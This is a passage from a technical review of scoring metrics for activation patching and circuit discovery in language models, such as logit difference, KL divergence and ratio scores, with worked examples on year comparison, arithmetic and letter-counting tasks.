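$$M = \frac{1}{n_+} \sum_{y > YY} z_y \; - \frac{1}{n_-} \sum_{y \le YY} z_y$$

A constant added to every year's logit now cancels. Xu measured a score of this type, the logit gap, in the three billion-parameter models.

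The other repair adds up the probabilities first and takes logarithms afterwards. The log-odds of the two sets are

$$L = \ln \sum_{y > YY} p(y) \; - \; \ln \sum_{y \le YY} p(y)$$

The softmax denominator cancels here too, so L depends only on the logits of the years. If each set contains one token, M and L both equal the ordinary logit difference.

To see how the scores differ, suppose the start year ends in 32 and only five endings are possible. Their logits are 0 for 20, 1 for 31, 3 for 33, 4 for 40 and −2 for 99. All other tokens together have the same weight as one token with a logit of 2.

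| Change to the output | Probability difference | Summed logits | Mean-logit difference | Set log-odds | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 4 | 1.17 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Every token's logit raised by 1 | 0.83 | 5 | 1.17 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Every year's logit raised by 1 | 0.88 | 5 | 1.17 | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| Logit of 99 raised by 4 | 0.84 | 8 | 2.50 | 3.09 | 0.07 |
| Logits of 33 and 40 swapped | 0.83 | 4 | 1.17 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
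| Logits of 31 and 33 swapped | 0.42 | 0 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Both repaired metrics, the mean-logit difference and the log-odds, stay the same when the logits of all years rise equally, whether or not the logits of other tokens rise too. They differ when the logit of 99 rises by 4. The probability of 99 then goes from 0.2% to 8%, and the model becomes only slightly more likely to give a valid year. The mean-logit difference more than doubles, while the log-odds rise by 0.09. This is because the mean gives every year the same weight, including years the model would almost never write, whereas the log-odds weight each year by its share of its own set's probability. Summed logits also give unlikely years full weight, which could explain the detection of head 10.4, though Zhang and Nanda's experiment doesn't test this.

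The mean-logit difference has an advantage for finding components because it is linear in the logits. The effects of separate components therefore roughly add up, as they do for logit difference. The log-odds aren't linear in the logits once a set contains several tokens.

The log-odds also become hard to interpret when one set has almost no probability. If the later years hold about 0.9, cutting the probability of the wrong years from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the log-odds by 2.3, even though the model's answers hardly change. Moving from 0.45 on each set to 0.82 on the later years and 0.08 on the wrong ones raises the log-odds by about the same amount. Because log-odds depend only on the ratio, a model with 0.85 on later years and 0.05 on the rest has log-odds of 2.83, the same as a model with 0.0085 and 0.0005 that has almost stopped writing years. Anyone using log-odds should also report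 the total probability on years.

### What KL divergence adds and loses

The last two rows of the table both have a KL divergence of 0.40. Swapping 33 and 40 changes the model's most likely answer from one valid year to another, while swapping 31 and 33 puts 23% of the probability on 31, which is before the war's start year. KL divergence compares probabilities token by token and ignores the order of the numbers, so it can't distinguish a patch that moves probability between valid years from one that moves it to an invalid year.

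Divergence needs no list of right answers and works for any next-token prediction. Hanna and colleagues suggest it for tasks where performance is hard to quantify but researchers can build pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. It also detects changes that the threshold scores miss, such as the swap of 33 and 40.

Conmy and colleagues give a second argument for KL divergence in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. A search that maximises a task score can find a circuit that does the task better than the full model and therefore describes the model poorly. KL divergence from the full model is zero only when the outputs match, so it also penalises a circuit for outperforming the model. Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed of the metrics they tried.

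### Effects on automated circuit discovery

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, replacing the activation on one connection, or edge, at a time with the activation from a corrupted prompt. If the score worsens by less than a chosen threshold, it removes the edge permanently. With probability difference as the score, ACDC always removes an edge if doing so improves performance, but with KL divergence it keeps such an edge if removing it moves the output far enough from the original model's output.

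To compare scores, they ran the search at many thresholds and checked the edges against the greater-than circuit found by hand. They summarised each series of runs with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 if some threshold separates the circuit's edges perfectly from all others and around 0.5 for random guesses. They also tested two older pruning methods, one that ranks components by gradients (HISP) and one that learns which components to keep (subnetwork probing).

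| Method | 01 prompts, KL divergence | 01 prompts, probability difference | Zeros, KL divergence | Zeros, probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| HISP | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.163 | 0.639 |

ACDC does far better with KL divergence than with probability difference. The known circuit came from experiments that used probability difference, so the comparison wasn't biased towards KL divergence. But the advantage depends on the algorithm. The other two methods do about equally well with either score on the 01 prompts, and subnetwork probing does much worse with KL divergence when it replaces activations with zeros. The advantage also varies by task. ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with logit difference on the John and Mary task, but 0.982 and 0.972 on completing Python documentation.

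Probability difference can be useful despite its AUC of 0.461. ACDC's best-known greater-than result came from a run with this metric, which found a circuit of 68 edges, all among the 262 in the earlier circuit used as the reference. The AUC also covers other thresholds, and Conmy and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions about the gaps between them.

Some faster methods can't use plain KL divergence. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) estimates the effects of all patches at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the score's gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with that activation in the unpatched run. KL divergence from the unpatched run is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero and the method would estimate no effect for any patch. Syed and colleagues instead use task scores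 such as probability difference. Later versions of the method avoid the problem by taking gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted activations.

Rounding can also distort KL divergence. The formula divides by the second distribution's probabilities, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite values for Pythia-160M, a small open model, because the computer rounded some tiny probabilities to exactly zero. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) scored 32,477 edges of GPT-2 small on the greater-than task in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Compared with a 64-bit calculation from the same logits, 45.8% of the scores were wrong, including 3,271 that were negative, which KL divergence cannot be. The ranking barely changed because most of these edges have almost no effect, and the top 1,000 edges were the same. On the John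 and Mary task in a lower-precision format, only 2.5% of the scores were wrong, but the top 1,000 edges overlapped by just 84.9%. Rounding errors therefore interfere with finding a circuit when they affect the leading edges, but not when they affect scores near zero.

Newer work provides little evidence on whether rankings stay the same when the score changes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses logit difference for answers with one right and one wrong token and probability difference for other tasks, and reports that its experiments with KL divergence led to qualitatively the same conclusions. Those conclusions concern how much discovered circuits vary, so they don't establish that the same edges rank highest under each score.

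### Why published baselines differ

Studies report different greater-than scores for the unmodified GPT-2 small even when they use the same formula. The third row comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, by O'Neill and Bui.

| Study | Prompts | Full model | Circuit found by hand | Activations used outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
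| Hanna and colleagues | 10,000 | 81.7% | 72.7% | From 01 prompts |
| Conmy and colleagues | 100 | 84% | 72% | From 01 prompts |
| O'Neill and Bui | 100 | 76.96% | 71.30% | From 01 prompts, attention heads only |
| Hsu and colleagues | 100 | 81.7% | 76.8% | Average over 100 impossible prompts, attention heads only |

Sampling accounts for some of the spread. O'Neill and Bui's standard deviation is 26.82 points, so their average has a standard error of 2.7 points and is 1.8 standard errors below Hanna's figure. Their standard deviation is also well above Hanna's 19.3, which suggests a different mix of prompts. They sampled start years beginning with 12 to 18, whereas the template Hanna and colleagues describe uses 11 to 17.

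Hsu and colleagues' 81.7% may not be a separate measurement. Both it and the 72.7% they list for the circuit without most of its MLPs match Hanna's corresponding figures to the last digit, which would be surprising in a fresh sample of 100 prompts.

The circuit scores also differ because the studies test different parts of the model. Hsu and colleagues leave all the MLPs intact and replace only the attention heads outside the circuit, using activations averaged over prompts whose end year falls in an earlier century than the start year. Their test therefore keeps more of the model than Hanna's does, and the circuit scores higher.

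O'Neill and Bui also measured the fully corrupted run, which most comparisons leave out. With every attention head's activation taken from the 01 prompts, GPT-2 small had a probability difference of −40.32%. The circuit found by hand has 71.30 / 76.96 = 92.6% of the full model's score by simple division, but on a scale from the corrupted run to the clean one it recovers

$$\frac{71.30 + 40.32}{76.96 + 40.32} = 95.2\%$$

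The corrupted score has a standard deviation of 55.28 points because the damage depends heavily on the start year. A different mix of start years would change this baseline and every result normalised against it.

Comparisons between discovery methods also depend on the choice of score. O'Neill and Bui average each competing method's AUC under KL divergence with its AUC under the task score, then compare their own method with that average. For ACDC on greater-than edges with the 01 prompts, Conmy and colleagues' figures would average to 0.66, well below the 0.853 that ACDC reaches with KL divergence alone. Hsu and colleagues compare their method with the KL version of ACDC, a stronger baseline.

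## Scoring arithmetic answers that fit in one token

An addition problem has only one right answer, so scoring it doesn't require combining dozens of valid years. Exact-token metrics work on arithmetic if the right answer is a single token and there is a definite wrong answer to compare it with. Researchers choose problems that meet these conditions, but each way of choosing them leaves something untested.

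### Choosing problems with one-token answers

Researchers usually keep the numbers small enough for each answer to fit in one token. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) used operands and results from 1 to 300 for GPT-J. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) could go up to 1,000 with Llama 3 8B. The original LLaMA's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so Stolfo and colleagues tested that model only on problems with single-digit results.

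These limits also restrict the kind of problem. Results can't be negative or fractional, and a product of at most 300 needs at least one factor of 17 or less. An addition with a single-digit result never involves carrying, so the LLaMA experiments provide no evidence on how the model carries. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for models with single-digit tokens, since the methods people use for arithmetic depend on separating a number into digits.

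Many studies also drop the prompts that the model gets wrong, as Nikankin and colleagues do, and Zhang and Nanda in their work on GPT-J. This filter ensures that the correct token is the one the model prefers. But it removes the cases that would show how mistakes arise and biases the sample towards easy problems. In tests by Stolfo and colleagues, GPT-J got 69.3% of additions right but only 40.8% of divisions, so the filter would have removed more than half of the divisions. They kept wrong answers in at least one analysis, where they counted how often a patch corrected them.

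Researchers can also ask a comparison question with a "yes" or "no" answer, such as "Is 48213 more than 48199?" The operands can then have any number of digits, and the score is an ordinary logit difference between the two labels. This doesn't test whether the model can write out the number it represents internally. Like the probability difference, the score also misses any change that stays on one side of the threshold, such as 48213 becoming 48200 inside the model. A model that lost the number would still be right about half the time if the two answers are equally common.

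### The ratio score

Stolfo and colleagues patch between two prompts that differ only in their operands. Let r be the right answer to the source prompt and r′ the right answer to the receiving prompt. When the source prompt is "41 + 25 =" and the receiving prompt is "41 + 32 =", r is 66 and r′ is 73. Write P_rec for probabilities in the receiving run before the patch and P_pat for probabilities in the patched run. The score, which they call the indirect effect, is

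$$IE = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{pat}(r) - P_{rec}(r)}{P_{rec}(r)} + \frac{P_{rec}(r') - P_{pat}(r')}{P_{pat}(r')}\right]$$

The left fraction, or rise term, is the relative rise in the probability of the source prompt's answer. The right fraction, or fall term, measures how far the receiving prompt's own answer has fallen. The rise term divides by the probability before the patch and the fall term by the probability after it, so in both cases the smaller number is the divisor when the patch works as intended. Each term is a ratio minus 1, which gives a simpler form:

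$$IE = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{pat}(r)}{P_{rec}(r)} + \frac{P_{rec}(r')}{P_{pat}(r')}\right] - 1$$

A patch that changes neither probability scores 0. The score can't fall to −1 or below, but it has no upper limit.

The notation is easy to misread because an asterisk marks the patched run in two of the papers and the unpatched receiving run in the other. Stolfo and colleagues also use "clean" for the run that receives the patch, while Zhang and Nanda use it for the source run.

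| | Stolfo and colleagues | Zhang and Nanda | Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the source prompt | r | r | r′ |
| Answer to the receiving prompt | r′ | r′ | r |
| Receiving run before the patch | P | P with an asterisk | P |
| Patched run | P with an asterisk | P with "pt" | P with an asterisk |

Once the symbols are translated, all three papers give the same formula.

The patch that raised the logit difference between 66 and 73 from −3 to 1 (the source run scored 5) also raised the probability of 66 from 0.043 to 0.658, which gives a rise term of 14.4. It lowered the probability of 73 from 0.857 to 0.242, which gives a fall term of 2.5. The ratio score is the average of the two terms, 8.5. Replacing the whole input would score 80.6, so by this measure the patch achieves about a tenth of the possible effect, compared with half by logit difference and nearly three quarters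 by the probability of 66.

The ratio score is so much lower relative to its maximum because it grows exponentially with the logit difference. As a check on their metric, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the GPT-J analysis with logarithms in place of relative changes:

$$\ln\frac{P_{pat}(r)}{P_{rec}(r)} + \ln\frac{P_{rec}(r')}{P_{pat}(r')}$$

This equals the change in the logit difference between r and r′ before normalisation. If that change is Δ, the ratio score is at least e^(Δ/2) − 1, so a change of 4 scores at least 6.4 and a change of 8 scores at least 53.6. Both metrics identified the same places in GPT-J, so the main findings don't depend on the exponential scale.

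### Separating operands from results

Stolfo and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. For GPT-J they used 50 pairs of prompts for each combination of six wordings and four operations, or 1,200 pairs in all. Each prompt began with two solved examples. They patched the output of every MLP and attention layer at every position.

In GPT-J, the largest effects appeared in the first MLP at the operands, and at the last token in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. A large effect at the last token could mean that a layer carries the operands there or that it produces the result. To separate these, the researchers patched between prompts with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching should still have an effect in a layer that carries operands, but little in one that produces the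 result.

With equal results, r and r′ are the same token, and the score becomes

$$IE = \frac{1}{2}\left(x + \frac{1}{x}\right) - 1, \qquad x = \frac{P_{pat}(r)}{P_{rec}(r)}$$

With equal results, the score is never negative, and doubling the answer's probability gives the same score as halving it, 0.25. The score therefore measures how much a patch changes the answer's probability, in either direction. Raw scores from the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because with different results r usually starts out very unlikely and its probability can rise many times over, while with equal results r may already have most of the probability.

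A second quantity, relative importance, makes the comparison fairer. It is the sum of ln(IE + 1) over the MLPs in the second half of the model at the last token, divided by the same sum over all MLPs at all positions. The logarithm undoes most of the exponential growth, and the division limits the comparison to layers within one experiment.

| Model | Answers allowed | Accuracy | Relative importance, different results | Relative importance, same result |
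|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1 to 300 | 67.8% | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers as words | one to twenty | 81.3% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1 to 300 | 59.9% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | Single digits | 97.2% | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat | Single digits | 85.6% | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The late MLPs lose most of their importance in every row when the result stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that attention carries the operands to the last token and that the late MLPs there produce the result. The accuracies aren't comparable between rows, because the models with single-digit tokens were tested on easier problems.

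Two control tasks suggest that this pattern is specific to arithmetic. When GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt ("Paul has..."), the late MLPs' relative importance was 8.7%. When it had to recall facts, such as which country a capital belongs to, it was 4.2%. Repeating a number is the more useful control because its answers are also numerals. Within layer 19, the 400 neurons with the largest effects on arithmetic overlapped by 22% with those for repeating a number. The overlap between arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words was 50%, and two random sets of 400 would overlap by 9.8%.

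### How tiny probabilities inflate the score

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-J's additions, subtractions and multiplications, patching one MLP layer at a time at the last token. They drew 200 prompts and discarded those the model got wrong. The ratio score showed the same peak in the late layers, and the peak was extremely pronounced when the corrupted prompt had different operands. Their explanation is that the rise term usually dominates the fall term, because the score divides by the corrupted run's probability for the right answer to the clean problem, which is almost zero.

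Two invented patches on different pairs of prompts show how much this matters. Patch A raises the probability of the source answer r from 0.001 to 0.01, and patch B raises it from 0.1 to 0.4.

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of r | 0.001 → 0.01 | 0.1 → 0.4 |
| Probability of r′ | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.6 → 0.3 |
| Rise term | 9 | 3 |
| Fall term | 0.02 | 1 |
| Ratio score | 4.5 | 2 |
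| Change in probability of r | 0.009 | 0.3 |
| Change in logit difference | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Patch B makes r the model's most likely answer, while patch A leaves r′ at a probability of 0.88. A's ratio score is nevertheless more than twice B's. B scores about 33 times as high as A on probability, and the two are almost equal on logit difference.

The small divisor does not affect the rise term's ranking of layers within a single prompt, because every layer's change in probability is divided by the same P_rec(r). It can distort the ranking when scores are averaged over prompts. Suppose 99 prompts behave like patch B and score 2 each, and in one more prompt the probability of r rises from 0.000001 to 0.01 while that of r′ stays the same. That prompt scores about 5,000 and raises the average score from 2 to 52, but it raises the average change in logit difference only from 2.08 to 2.15. A layer can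 therefore appear to dominate because of a few prompts on which r remained very unlikely even after patching.

The rise term isn't always larger than the fall term. In the example with 66 and 73, replacing the whole input gave a rise term of 19.9 and a fall term of 141.3, because the probability of 73 had dropped to nearly zero. Patching one layer rarely lowers the receiving answer's probability that far.

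The corruption method also changes how sharp the peak looks. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the operands instead of replacing them, the right answer kept a noticeable probability, so the ratio score was much less inflated. Replacing the operands also gave sharper peaks in probability and logit difference, up to four times sharper for addition and subtraction, though the two methods gave nearly the same results for multiplication. On factual questions, noise gave the sharper peaks.

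### Different wrong answers with the same score

These metrics all track only two tokens. Suppose the correct answer is 42 for the receiving prompt and 66 for the source prompt. Three patches change the output as follows.

| | 42 | 43 | 66 | 92 | Other tokens | Ratio score | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving run | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | | |
| Answer becomes 43 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 2.08 |
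| Answer becomes 92 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 2.08 |
| Answer stays 42 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3.5 | 2.08 |

The first patch moves the answer by 1, to 43, the second moves it by 50, to 92, and the third doesn't change it, yet all three get the same ratio score and the same logit difference. These scores make the first two patches appear to carry information about 66, although neither changes its probability. Scoring only the probability of 66 would separate the third patch from the first two, but it would give both of those 0.

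### Neurons that promote a range of answers

Nikankin and colleagues used the ratio score to find the neurons behind arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Unlike Stolfo and colleagues, they put no solved examples in their prompts, and the two prompts in a pair could differ in the operation as well as the operands, as in "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". For each operation, they used 100 prompts to find the important components and another 100 to test them.

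The researchers found few important attention heads, and in Llama 3 8B about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the middle and late MLPs were enough for the arithmetic. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern and promote the answers that fit it. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others respond to an even first operand or to an operand within some range. The researchers could assign 91% of the top neurons to such a heuristic. They conclude that the model reaches its answer by adding up many weak rules rather than by following a general algorithm or recalling each answer from memory.

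The choice of prompt pair matters because a neuron can respond to a range of results. For example, a neuron that is active for results from 150 to 180 is active for 226 − 68 = 158 but inactive for a counterfactual subtraction with a result of 38, so patching it reveals its effect. If the counterfactual result were 160, the neuron would be active in both runs and patching it would change little. Random pairs usually have results far apart, which makes them useful for finding neurons that respond to broad ranges but less useful for finding what distinguishes 158 from 160.

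To test whole circuits, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. They then divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, and rescaled this ratio so that 0 means all components were averaged and 1 means the full model. The Llama 3 8B circuit scored 0.96, but this isn't its accuracy, because a circuit can score high on a problem it gets wrong. For example, if the right answer, 158, has a logit of 19 and 157 has the highest logit, 20, the circuit answers wrongly with a ratio of 0.95. If the ratio for the fully averaged model is 0.5, the rescaled score is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9.

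More direct evidence comes from switching off all the neurons of one heuristic, which lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that fit the heuristic, and by less on others. This shows that the neurons matter, but accuracy treats all wrong answers alike. The size of the errors would test the explanation further, because losing a neuron for the range 150 to 180 ought to permit distant errors, while losing one that separates odd from even results ought to produce near misses.

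Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit. The model's errors therefore seem to come from weak or unreliable heuristics rather than missing ones.

### Three operands and the model's own wrong answer

In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) selected three-operand problems that the model gets wrong on its own but right after one solved example, such as "1 + 3 + 4 = 8". They patched activations from the prompt with the example into the one without it. Most experiments used numbers from 0 to 20, written as digits or words, but those on Llama 3.1 8B used numbers from 0 to 999.

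Their score is the unnormalised change in the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong answer that the model originally gave. This gives every prompt a relevant competitor. But the difference always starts below zero, so a patch that only flattens the output gets a positive score. If the original wrong answer was a word or a symbol, a patch can also raise the score just by making the model more likely to write a numeral.

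In Pythia 12B, patching the first MLP layer at the example's result had a large effect, so the researchers changed the example to find out why.

| Example's result | Patching effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8, unchanged | 3.16 | 100% |
| 15, a wrong number | 2.53 | 37.4% |
| "eight", the right number in another format | 1.53 | 30.6% |
| "fifteen", wrong in both ways | 1.38 | 29.2% |
| A random symbol | 0.71 | 0% |

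Polyakov and colleagues conclude that the example's format matters more than its correctness, but exact-token scoring exaggerates the difference. They report that models often answered in the wrong format after an example in the wrong format, and this scoring counts "fifteen" as an error when the expected token is 15, even if the model added correctly. The starting accuracy is 100% because they kept only problems that the original example had fixed, so changing the example could lower accuracy but not raise it.

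Another experiment supports their conclusion more directly. They averaged the outputs of selected attention heads over many solved examples and added the resulting vector to runs without an example. In Pythia 12B, this raised accuracy on problems written in digits from 48.6% to 64.3%, the same accuracy the model reached with an example. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy from 30.0% to 55.0%, below the 76.7% reached with an example. The vector is unlikely to contain instructions for a particular sum because it averages over different operations.

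### Counting letters with three possible answers

Letter counting keeps the answers small without restricting operands. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, 2026) asked twelve Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word, with answers from 1 to 3. They created the corrupted prompt by changing the word, the letter or both, so that the count changed. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1".

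Their score is the logit of the right count minus the average logit of the two most likely wrong tokens, which are nearly always the other two counts. They normalise it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. They prefer logits to probabilities because a token's probability falls very quickly once other tokens overtake it, so the share of it that patching restores is noisy.

Because the score subtracts the average logit of the wrong answers, it can be positive even when the model answers incorrectly. The researchers kept only pairs in which the clean run scored above 0 and at least 0.5 more than the corrupted run. If the clean run's logits are 3 for the right count and 4 and 0 for the other two, it scores 3 − 2 = 1 and can pass this filter, although the model's answer is wrong. In models that nearly always answer "1", the filter may also favour clean prompts whose right answer is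 1.

The combined result weights each score by its own size so that many near-zero scores don't dilute a few large ones, but this makes strong effects look more typical than they are. If a component scores 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on nine others, its plain average is 0.18 and its weighted average is 0.5. The weighted average helps find components that sometimes matter a lot, but it doesn't estimate their usual effect.

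Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the right count in their early and middle layers, but that the last MLPs then suppress it, sometimes together with final-layer attention heads.

### Off-by-one addition and a map of all ten digits

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studies a task where the two scored answers are always consecutive integers. The prompt contains examples in which every sum is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and then asks for 3 + 3. The model can follow the examples and answer 7, or add normally and answer 6. The source prompt has the same addition problems with correct sums. The patching experiments used numbers from 0 to 9 and were run mostly on Gemma 2 9B.

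The score is the logit of the ordinary sum minus the logit of the sum plus one, rescaled by the gap between the two unpatched runs. Its sign is the opposite of the usual normalised effect, so −100% means that a patch has fully restored ordinary addition. Head 7 in layer 39 scores −27%, which is a normalised effect of 0.27. A score of 0% means only that the patch changed nothing, although the paper describes it as a model that still favours the off-by-one answer. In the circuit search, where each prompt had four examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer only 33% of the time.

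The search found six attention heads that carry the "+1" from the examples to the new problem. With sixteen examples, accuracy on off-by-one addition was 86%. Replacing the outputs of these six heads with those from the ordinary prompt cut accuracy to 0%, and the model answered every problem with the ordinary sum. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Similar circuits appeared in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and the mechanism also worked in multiple-choice questions whose answer letters were shifted by one.

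Ye and colleagues then scored all ten digits rather than two tokens. They gave the model prompts where it only has to repeat a digit, such as "2=2" followed by "3=", and added one head's output from the off-by-one task. For each input digit x, they recorded the change in every digit's logit, which gives a ten-by-ten map for each head. No single head adds one, but nine heads together do. Head 39.7 promotes x + 1, head 32.1 promotes every digit above x, head 24.9 suppresses x and head 28.6 suppresses x − 1.

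Three of those nine heads, including 24.9 and 28.6, missed the 2% cut-off in the original search, with scores between 1% and 2% in magnitude. Judging by the map, head 28.6 may have missed it because the head suppresses 5 when the ordinary sum is 6, while the two-token score compares only 6 and 7. The map needs a logit for every possible answer, and one run of the model provides those only if every answer is a single token.

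## Scoring answers that span several tokens

When an answer takes several tokens, the researcher can score one of them, score the whole sequence, or let the model write its answer and check the text. The examples in this section assume that each digit is a separate token.

### Scores that use one digit

The first token takes the least compute to score, because one run on the prompt gives its probability. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation, scores only the first digit of the answer in its four-digit additions. It bases this choice partly on patching results in which the last prompt token mattered most, and it also cites an earlier finding that models predict the first token of a name about as accurately as the full name. That finding only weakly supports scoring numbers this way, because the start of a name usually leaves few possible endings, while a leading 2 leaves a hundred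 possible three-digit numbers. In Singh and Strouse's additions, GPT-3.5 nearly always got the first token right and the whole answer wrong.

If the two candidate answers are 203 and 208, a first-token score can't separate them. Both begin with the token 2, so the logit difference is 0 in every run, and the normalised effect is 0 divided by 0.

Researchers can solve this problem by comparing logits at the first token where the answers differ. Here, they add "20" to the end of the prompt and compare the logits of "3" and "8" at the next position. This is an ordinary logit difference, so it keeps the advantages described earlier, but it only measures the effect of patching when the model has already written "20".

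A researcher with a hypothesis about one column of an addition can score that column's digit instead. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026), which trains very small models and doesn't use patching, illustrates what this adds. On three tests with three-digit numbers, the models got between 0% and 0.72% of answers exactly right, which says almost nothing about why they fail. At the hundreds position, however, the digit that would merely mark a carry had a much higher logit than the true digit, by 98.9 to 288.0 on average. The models were treating the hundreds digit as a carry flag. (The size of these margins means little, since a logit difference of 20 already makes one digit almost 500 million times as likely as the other.)

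A digit score doesn't show whether the patch also disturbed the other digits. To check this, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) measures the probability of answers that mix digits from the two runs. Suppose the receiving run's answer is 347 and the source run's is 582. Patching the units components should produce 342, patching the tens components should produce 387, and patching the hundreds components should produce 547. In all the models tested, the probability of the expected mixture rose substantially, while the probabilities of mixtures with two or three source digits changed little. But according to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, which reviews this work, the patches failed to adjust carries properly.

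### The log-probability of the whole answer

The sequence log-probability adds up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens, each computed with the earlier answer tokens supplied. For an answer a with tokens a₁ to a_T,

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.8, "0" a probability of 0.9 after "2", and "8" a probability of 0.5 after "20", then the probability of 208 is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36 and S(208) is −1.02. The researcher can get all three probabilities without generating any text, by adding the answer to the prompt and running the model once. This procedure is called teacher forcing.

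To compare two answers, the researcher subtracts one score from the other. For 208 and 203, the shared digits cancel:

$$S(208) - S(203) = \ln P(8 \mid 20) - \ln P(3 \mid 20)$$

The whole-answer margin is therefore the same as the logit difference at the last digit, so it misses the same effects. A patch could cut the probability of the leading 2 from 0.8 to 0.01, so that the model nearly always writes some other number, without changing the margin. Reporting S(208) and S(203) separately would show this drop, since both would fall by 4.4.

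When the answers differ earlier, the margin covers several digits:

$$S(200) - S(199) = \ln\frac{P(2)}{P(1)} + \ln\frac{P(0 \mid 2)}{P(9 \mid 1)} + \ln\frac{P(0 \mid 20)}{P(9 \mid 19)}$$

Only the first term is a logit difference. In each of the other two, the probabilities are conditioned on different preceding text, so their softmax denominators don't cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda's main argument for logit difference is that the effects of separate components roughly add up, and this argument is weaker for such pairs.

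### Answers of different lengths

Multiplying the probabilities of "1" and "7" gives the total probability of all texts that begin with 17, including 172 and 1750. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) calls this a prefix probability. To score 17 itself, the researcher must also multiply by the probability that the number stops there. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) includes such a factor in the probability of a complete string, using the probability of an end-of-sequence symbol after the last token.

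Suppose the model writes "1" with a probability of 0.5, and then "7" with a probability of 0.6. After "17", it writes "2" with a probability of 0.7 and ends the number with a probability of 0.2. After "172", it ends the number with a probability of 0.95.

| Answer | Without the end marker | With the end marker |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 172 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

If the score leaves out the end marker, 17 scores higher than 172, although the model writes 172 more than three times as often. No patch could reverse this ranking, because S(172) equals S(17) plus the log-probability of the 2, which is never positive.

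Unless the score includes the end of the number, the probability of 12 also covers everything from 120 to 129 and from 1200 to 1299. *LLM Processes* (2024), which uses language models to predict numerical data, avoids this by putting an end marker after every value. In ordinary text, a number can end with a full stop, a line break or a space. The researcher can give the model solved examples that all use the same ending, or add up the probabilities of all tokens that can't continue the number. Commas and full stops are ambiguous, since "17," may be the start of 17,200 and "17." the start of 17.5.

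For numbers, the summed log-probability is a better score than the average per token, which some studies use to adjust for length. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) divides the sum by the number of tokens in the answer. This keeps long text answers from scoring lower merely because they are long, but a number's length helps determine its value. Suppose the model writes 9 with a probability of 0.3 and 12 with a probability of 0.2, and always ends both numbers correctly. Counting the end token, the averages per token are −0.60 and −0.54, so the average ranks 12 first even though the model writes 9 more often.

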